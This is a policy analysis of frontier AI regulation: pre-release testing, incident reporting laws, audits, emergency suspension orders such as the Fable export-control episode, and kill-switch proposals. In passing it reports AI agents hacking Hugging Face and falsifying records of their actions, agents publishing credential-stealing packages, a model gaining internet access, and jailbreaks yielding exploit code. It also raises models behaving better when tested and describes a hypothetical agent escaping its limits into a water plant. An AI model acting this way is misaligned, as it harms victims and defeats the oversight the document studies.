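A review that finishes on time can still pass a dangerous model. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives several reasons. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite earlier testing. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards through further training for as little as $200. Connecting a model to new tools can also give it abilities it lacked during testing.

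The problem in those older examples remains. Testers examine a model for a few weeks, but millions of people may use it afterward, and the developer keeps changing it. Developers would delay useful repairs if every small update needed a new review, but if no updates did, a developer could get approval for a weak version and then make it more capable. OpenAI's proposal calls for clear thresholds for retesting but doesn't set them. A rule could require a new review when a model scores much higher on a dangerous task or gains a tool that lets it act outside the developer's systems.

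A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in use. Defenders of testing reply that it can be useful without catching every dangerous model. They can also point out that a model's abilities are harder to hide than its intentions. A tester who suspects that a model is deliberately failing can train a copy on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps. There is no equally good way to check whether a model that behaves well in tests would still do so when nobody was watching. Passing the tests is therefore better evidence that a model can't help make a weapon than that it will stay under control.

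If a law requires a developer to show that a model lacks a particular ability, testers can partly check this. Once models have that ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and testers must try to break them. Approval then requires more skilled testers and more time.

### Harm before release

Rules that applied only to release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents. CFG adds that someone could steal an unreleased model, so keeping it from customers does not remove the danger.

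American proposals differ on testing before internal use. Anthropic's framework would require a developer's risk reports to cover any internal model substantially riskier than those it sells, but employees could start using the model without an outside test. The SAFE AI Act draft would require tests before both internal use and release. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for much the same in a letter published by ARI (2026).

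Defenders of requiring approval at release choose that point because a release is easy to identify and exposes far more people to the model. Before then, researchers may try hundreds of intermediate versions, and requiring government approval for each one would halt their work. That would include safety research, since people can't study a model's behavior without running it.

This is a good argument against requiring approval for every experiment, but it doesn't justify exempting all internal use. A law could apply when a company first lets a model run code for long periods without supervision, or first gives it access to systems that hold other models' weights. Government evaluators inside the company could check those steps faster than officials waiting for paperwork.

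Testing also needs precautions. A law requiring developers to measure a model's hacking ability would make them run the model on hacking tasks, as OpenAI was doing in July. Before the main test began, a developer would have to show that its test environment could contain the model, because otherwise the required test could cause the kind of incident the law was meant to prevent.

### Drugs and aircraft

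Amodei compares AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which must all meet binding safety standards. The comparison with drugs is useful for thinking about the burden of proof, which American law puts on the drug company rather than the FDA. Drug trials also resemble a limited release of an AI model, since both expose a few people before many.

A drug company tests a fixed substance for a particular condition, while people use a general-purpose AI model for almost anything. Unlike a drug, a model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. Most importantly, AI models go out of date too quickly for trials that last years, so approval before release has to rely on quicker and less conclusive evidence.

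Aircraft certification seems a closer parallel to AI testing because engineers examine a complex machine before it carries passengers, but it relies on failure estimates that nobody can calculate for an AI model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a failure that would destroy a large airliner to be extremely improbable, which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support that figure because they understand how metal fatigues and how often parts fail. A law that demanded a comparable figure for AI would either ban every frontier model or encourage developers to make the number up.

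Aviation also shows what can happen when a regulator depends on the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and its own staff did not fully understand the flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. An AI agency would also be tempted to delegate, since the developer's employees would usually know the model far better than the agency's staff.

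## Reporting, audits and monitoring after release

Tests before release can't reveal everything a model will do once millions of people are using it, so lawmakers have written rules for gathering information after release. Under these rules, developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and, in some places, admit outside auditors. The rules also protect whistleblowers who think their company is hiding something.

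### Who learns what

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, follow that framework and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that the framework must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. Outsiders can then compare what a company promised with what it did, although the company may redact trade secrets and security details.

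In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that a report has to contain only the date of the incident, the reason the law covers it, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and some state agencies, but not to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. The public gets only an annual summary with the names removed.

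An audit shows regulators, and to some extent the public, whether a developer kept its promises. The auditor sees the developer's unredacted framework and records. But an auditor who checks only for compliance has to pass a developer that kept its promises, even if it promised very little.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out of these documents. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities or a manager about a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow coverage to late amendments. An engineer in another department who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

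### The five sets of rules

Dunne (2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared scope, definitions and core duties, in which California supplied the transparency rules, New York added an oversight office and Illinois added audits. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it into line with California's law.

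Developers can voluntarily sign and follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The details given here come from the text introduced on July 23 (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Rules | Who has the main duties | Outside audit | Must a developer report a loss of control that hurts nobody? |
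|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Optional | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Optional | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Required | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models mainly above 10^25 operations | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Only in some cases, such as a serious cybersecurity breach |
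| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Required every year | Yes |

Audits have been the hardest of these duties to get through a legislature. CSIS reports that California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and that New York legislators dropped their audit requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement.

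The deadlines differ more than the definitions. California allows 15 days for most incidents, and New York allows 72 hours. The EU Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours after a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

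A developer often knows little after three days. The EU Code deals with this by calling for a first report, updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the problem, and a final report. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report but doesn't require a fuller one later.

Maximum penalties differ by orders of magnitude. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The FRONTIER Act also sets a maximum of $1 million but counts each day as a new violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion for the same company.

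The compute thresholds leave out some risky models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models fell below California's threshold even though federal testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That restriction would be a mistake if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

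Developers can't see what people do with models that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the victims would probably notice it long before the model's developer did. The FRONTIER Act would let the public report incidents too, but only those involving frontier models.

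### What counts as an incident under the FRONTIER Act

The bill defines a critical safety incident as any one of four events:

- **Access to weights.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out. No harm is necessary.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of the model. No harm is necessary.
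- **Deception.** The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No harm is necessary, but a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

California's SB 53 has the same four categories, but a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer would not have to file an incident report with the state.

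Lawyers could still argue over the federal definition. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might say an agent that ignored one instruction was merely unreliable. The deception category requires developers to judge catastrophic risk, which they can't do with confidence, as LawAI says of California's version. LawAI would rather list events anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack without human direction.

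### Audits and assessments in the FRONTIER Act

The bill would require any developer with a frontier model to report incidents and publish a transparency report on each new model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they had followed it.

A third tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were good enough, including for internal use. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to judge than whether the company followed its own framework.

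The process after each assessment would work like this:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it will do about any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier says whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the first report, the developer sends the department the verifier's opinion and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

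A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could order the developer to suspend the model.

In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to amend the FRONTIER Act with rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's original sponsors, proposed revisions on November 19. The July text would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues' comparison of federal bills. Illinois could therefore keep its audits, and California could go further than Congress on reporting.

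### One near miss

Suppose an Irish water company uses an AI agent to clean up its billing software. The agent runs on a frontier model that a large American developer sells in Europe. The agent finds a password, gets around the limits the company set, and enters the control system of a treatment plant. An engineer cuts the connection before the agent changes anything. The company reports the incident to the developer at noon on March 1, 2028.

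Suppose also that the developer has signed the EU Code, that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act with its July reporting rules, and that the state laws are unchanged and still in force.

| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nothing, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer | None |
| RAISE Act | Nothing, for the same reason | None |
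| SB 315 | Nothing, for the same reason | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach | March 6 |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably a loss of control | Noon on March 4 |

If the agent had changed the chemical dose and made one customer ill, the developer would have had to tell New York by March 4 and California by March 16.

Whether the EU rules require a report depends on when the engineer stopped the agent. If the engineer had cut the connection a minute earlier, before the agent entered the control system, there would have been no breach and perhaps no duty to report. The FRONTIER Act handles that case better, since the agent had already escaped its limits. But a developer could argue that the water company, rather than the developer, lost control of the agent.

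### How aviation learns from near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

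The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in accounts of mistakes and close calls. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes warnings and makes the reports available to researchers. NASA runs the system because people in aviation were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licenses.

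Someone who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, so pilots have a selfish reason to report their own mistakes. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and serious incidents. Airlines must notify it immediately of accidents and of certain other events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody was hurt. The board can demand records and interview witnesses, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. The FAA must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. Because the board doesn't regulate airlines itself, it can also blame the FAA.

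AI law has nothing comparable. A developer that voluntarily reports a near miss to a state gets no protection, and the report may give an attorney general evidence against it. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the developer can still be penalized. LawAI suggests safe harbors to protect developers that report early and honestly, as does GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

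A safe harbor for companies would be riskier than one for pilots. A developer could run a dangerous test, report the result and claim protection. Legislators could limit this risk by copying aviation's exceptions, which deny protection for deliberate or harmful conduct. They could also let individual engineers report, since the aviation system relies on reports from individuals rather than airlines.

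Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in American aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. If a report described losing control of a thousand agents, anyone in the industry could probably guess which company was involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats anonymity as one of several design choices, along with whether a regulator or another agency receives the reports.

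AI also lacks an independent investigator with a right of entry. METR could examine the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave it access. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also recommends that developers write a "national security case" before deploying a model. After an incident, an investigator could work out which part of the developer's argument had been wrong.

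### What the laws have revealed so far

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53, and the law did not require a report. California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The AI agents injured nobody. Some had falsified records of their actions, which might have put the incident in the law's deception category, but only if the falsification showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

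OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident, but LawAI doubts that the wording of the AI Act clearly required it to. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The Act also applies most clearly to models on the European market, and an unreleased model caused most of the damage. OpenAI had released another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9, while the incident was under way.

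Two other incidents suggest that developers don't always read the European rules so broadly. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Reporting laws are meant to bring such incidents to light, but GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent ones from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies' own announcements.

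The published frameworks have been more useful to outsiders. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported this as a possible violation of SB 53. This is an accusation rather than a finding, but it was possible only because OpenAI had published a commitment that outsiders could compare with its conduct.

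There are no public statistics on incident reports yet. California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, and New York's law isn't in force. A summary with few incidents would be hard to interpret, because the most informative incident of 2026 didn't qualify for reporting.

California may fix some of this. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An executive order later told state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers events like the break-in. LawAI also wants the duty to cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, since outsiders can't tell whether the model mainly responsible for the break-in exceeded 10^26 operations.

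### Thin frameworks

SB 53 holds developers to the testing they promise, so a developer that promises weekly tests by two outside laboratories breaks the law if it misses a week, while a promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

According to Ziosi, California still has choices to make as it puts the law into practice, including how much detail a framework needs. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements. John Bailey of AEI defends required transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but a regulator could still require developers to name the tests they use and the results that would stop a release.

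Reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer learns the facts, so a company with poor monitoring could comply while reporting very late. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. LawAI would require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't benefit from not looking.

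### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer and its auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the audit's result. But the developer would still choose the auditor and could hire a more agreeable one the next year.

The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a solution to this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

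*ARI's Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would eventually assign an accredited verifier to each type of risk. This may be harder for AI because evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure whether a model is under control, whereas an inspector can measure smoke from a chimney twice and get similar answers. There are also so few qualified evaluators that the government might have to assign one that had recently worked for the developer.

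The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing instead. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This limit on liability might persuade cautious firms to become verifiers, but it also removes one reason for verifiers to be careful.

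### Reports that nobody has to act on

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. If a developer reported that a model had deceived its monitors, the office could pass on the description, but it couldn't make the developer explain how the deception worked or prove that it had fixed the problem.

Other states might not see the safety reports that developers file in New York. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help states learn from one another, but officials in another state would have no more power than those in New York to make a developer respond.

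The FRONTIER Act goes further. The Commerce Department would have to review every developer's incident report, and it could order the largest developers to undergo a new assessment after an incident. Only the review would be mandatory. Officials who read that an agent had entered a water plant's controls could order an assessment, ask the commerce secretary for an emergency order, or take no further action.

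## Orders to suspend a model in use

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would apply even to a model that millions of people already use. To suspend such a model, officials need legal authority and evidence that the model is dangerous enough, and the developer has to be able to switch it off. The developer also needs a way to challenge the order, and someone has to decide when to lift it. The US government had settled almost none of this in June 2026, when it used an export law to take a popular model offline.

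### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners that use it to defend software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

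At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a license to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

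The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, they were off by midnight. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Those users could still use its older models. Businesses that had built products on Fable got no warning, and their contracts may not have helped them much. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that contracts typically offer credits for short outages and may let a customer leave after a very long one, and that this outage, at 18 days, fell between the two.

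### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government didn't publish its evidence, so its case comes mostly from what officials and their allies said. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes David Sacks's claim that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

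Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

Anthropic's account is easier to check. The company later reported that three less capable models (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. An urgent order would have been reasonable if the officials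 were right that the workaround unlocked everything Mythos could do, but they gave the public no way to check that claim.

### How the order ended

On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls stayed in place for everyone else. The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

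In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same three commitments. Anthropic also offered designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power for joint research.

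Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also caused more false alarms. When the classifier flags a harmless coding request, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable.

None of this dealt with nationality, the supposed subject of the order. Foreigners got Fable back on the same terms as Americans, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department's concern about foreign users. The department was probably worried about the jailbreak rather than nationality, and export law was the quickest tool available.

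Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick did not define either condition, and he promised no notice, hearing or appeal. By September he trusted the company again. "They've done what we asked," he said in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Other developers can learn very little from this about what would get their own models suspended.

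### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a license, with immediate effect and no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used this power so broadly before.

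Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two legal problems with the order. First, the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Second, export law restricts the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights or source code. The department has written that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

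The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model by training another one on its answers, a practice called distillation. The rules on ordinary software weaken that reply. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the version that a computer runs does not, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

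Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to build hacking tools. But to justify banning all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters let such answers through, which was the fact in dispute. Rozenshtein also mentions that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law didn't cover it.

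Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Export law exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual statute on court review, so even a developer with a strong argument might have had trouble getting a judge to hear it.

Four House members asked for an explanation in a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had tested Fable, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

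### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July bill answers most of those questions in advance. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text of the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out this process:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
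2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must then share the evidence, show that it is adequate, and decide within 30 days.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. The secretary can't issue another one on the same facts.
4. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time.
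5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. A developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully breaks an order faces up to 10 years in prison.

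For developers, the main weakness is that the secretary who issues the order also decides the hearing. Except on constitutional claims, no judge can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, so one official could keep a model offline for 45 days.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan evidently wanted to prevent another Fable order, but the clause may not do so, because it covers only restrictions based on that kind of risk. Lutnick cited military intelligence, and a future secretary who did the same could argue that Section 8 didn't apply.

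### The SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's leaked draft

The draft SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to halt a model, and would also let the secretary block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which is probably an easier standard to meet than imminent catastrophe. If the act had been in force in June 2026, its evaluators inside Anthropic could have run the Amazon prompts on Fable and on weaker models the same afternoon. Officials and the company might then have agreed about the facts before anyone sent a letter.

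Anthropic has proposed two different standards for blocking a model. Its June framework required a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage overriding some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

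After what happened to Fable, it is understandable that Anthropic would want a judge involved. Courts can act quickly, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. The burden of proof is the bigger problem. A government that has just learned of a danger may have only one worrying demonstration and not yet know how far the danger extends, and that might not persuade a judge. A law could let officials suspend a model for a few days on weak evidence, then require them to convince a court. This would protect developers better than Section 8 does without making the government prove its case immediately.

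### Being able to switch a model off

An order to suspend a model works only if the developer can stop the model. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before training began. It would have put a similar duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters.

Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's working group, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that a mandatory kill switch would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete. The objection persisted even though legislators had already limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's own control. When Wiener rebuilt the bill around disclosure as SB 53, he left the shutdown duty out. Section 8 also leaves it out, so it would punish a developer for disobeying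 an order to suspend a model but wouldn't require the developer to prepare for one.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revived the idea in their AI Kill Switch Act. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the largest developers would always have to be able to contain their most powerful systems or switch them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing (Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*), so an exact repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not trigger this power.

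OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person, but 700 agents each taking one action every five seconds could take 4,900 more actions before the system stopped them. Stopping a model's output also wouldn't stop a program that an agent had already started on someone else's computer. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. If OpenAI heard about the attack on Hugging Face only from the victim, as California alleges, better detection would have mattered far more than a faster shutdown.

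A model that customers use is harder to stop than an internal job, because several companies may be running it. Fable was available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. A useful shutdown duty would require developers to practice stopping the model everywhere it runs.

### What each power could have done about Fable

The table applies these laws and proposals to the facts of June 12, 2026, as if each had been in force.

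| Law or proposal | What officials would have needed | Could they have stopped Fable that day? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used | A stated concern about military intelligence | Yes, in practice |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, for up to 45 days |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A judgment that Fable was unacceptably dangerous | Probably |
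| Anthropic's leaked draft | Proof to a court of imminent catastrophic risk | Probably not, on the public evidence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident | Probably not, since nobody had reported an attack |
| SB 1047's shutdown duty | A court order under some other provision | No, but Anthropic would have had a switch ready |

Section 8 could have kept Fable offline longer than the export controls did. A provisional order issued on June 12 could have lasted until July 27. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on June 13, the secretary would have had until July 13 to decide. But Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

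Section 8 allows restrictions on particular uses, so the secretary could also have written a narrower order that blocked only Fable's cybersecurity work. That would probably have been the best response to the jailbreak, if Anthropic could have reliably separated cybersecurity work from other uses.

Anthropic's best argument, that weaker models could do the same thing, might have been less useful under Section 8 than it sounds. The bill disregards risks from information that is already public, but only if the public can get it from something other than an AI model, so the same answer from GPT-5.5 wouldn't qualify. Anthropic could still have argued that Fable made no material contribution to the danger, and it would have been odd for the secretary to suspend one model while rival models provided the same help.

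### Copies that nobody can recall

All of these powers assume that a company controls the model, which is no longer true once people have downloaded its weights. Section 8 only partly addresses these copies. An order would cover modified versions and new models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and were acting together with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights earlier would be free to keep running them. Even if Congress extended the order to everyone, officials would have to find the copies, and many would be abroad.

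The government could ask cloud companies to stop hosting the model. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to have a similar ability. Ending hosting would stop large-scale use by law-abiding businesses, but not use by someone who owned enough chips to run one copy, which may be all that a person building a weapon needs.

### Customers who depend on the model

A suspension can also do harm, and can do more the longer the model has been in use. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. If the model is suspended on a Friday evening, the hospital may have too few pharmacists on duty to check prescriptions by hand. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Section 8 has no such requirement. It also allows only the developer to ask for a hearing, although the developer's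 customers may know much more about what would go wrong.

Spencer Fane advises customers to plan for a sudden loss of service, such as by requiring a supplier to show that it can move them to another model. Regulators could require hospitals and power companies to plan in the same way. This would also help the public, because officials are more likely to hesitate over a necessary order if they think it will shut down a hospital.

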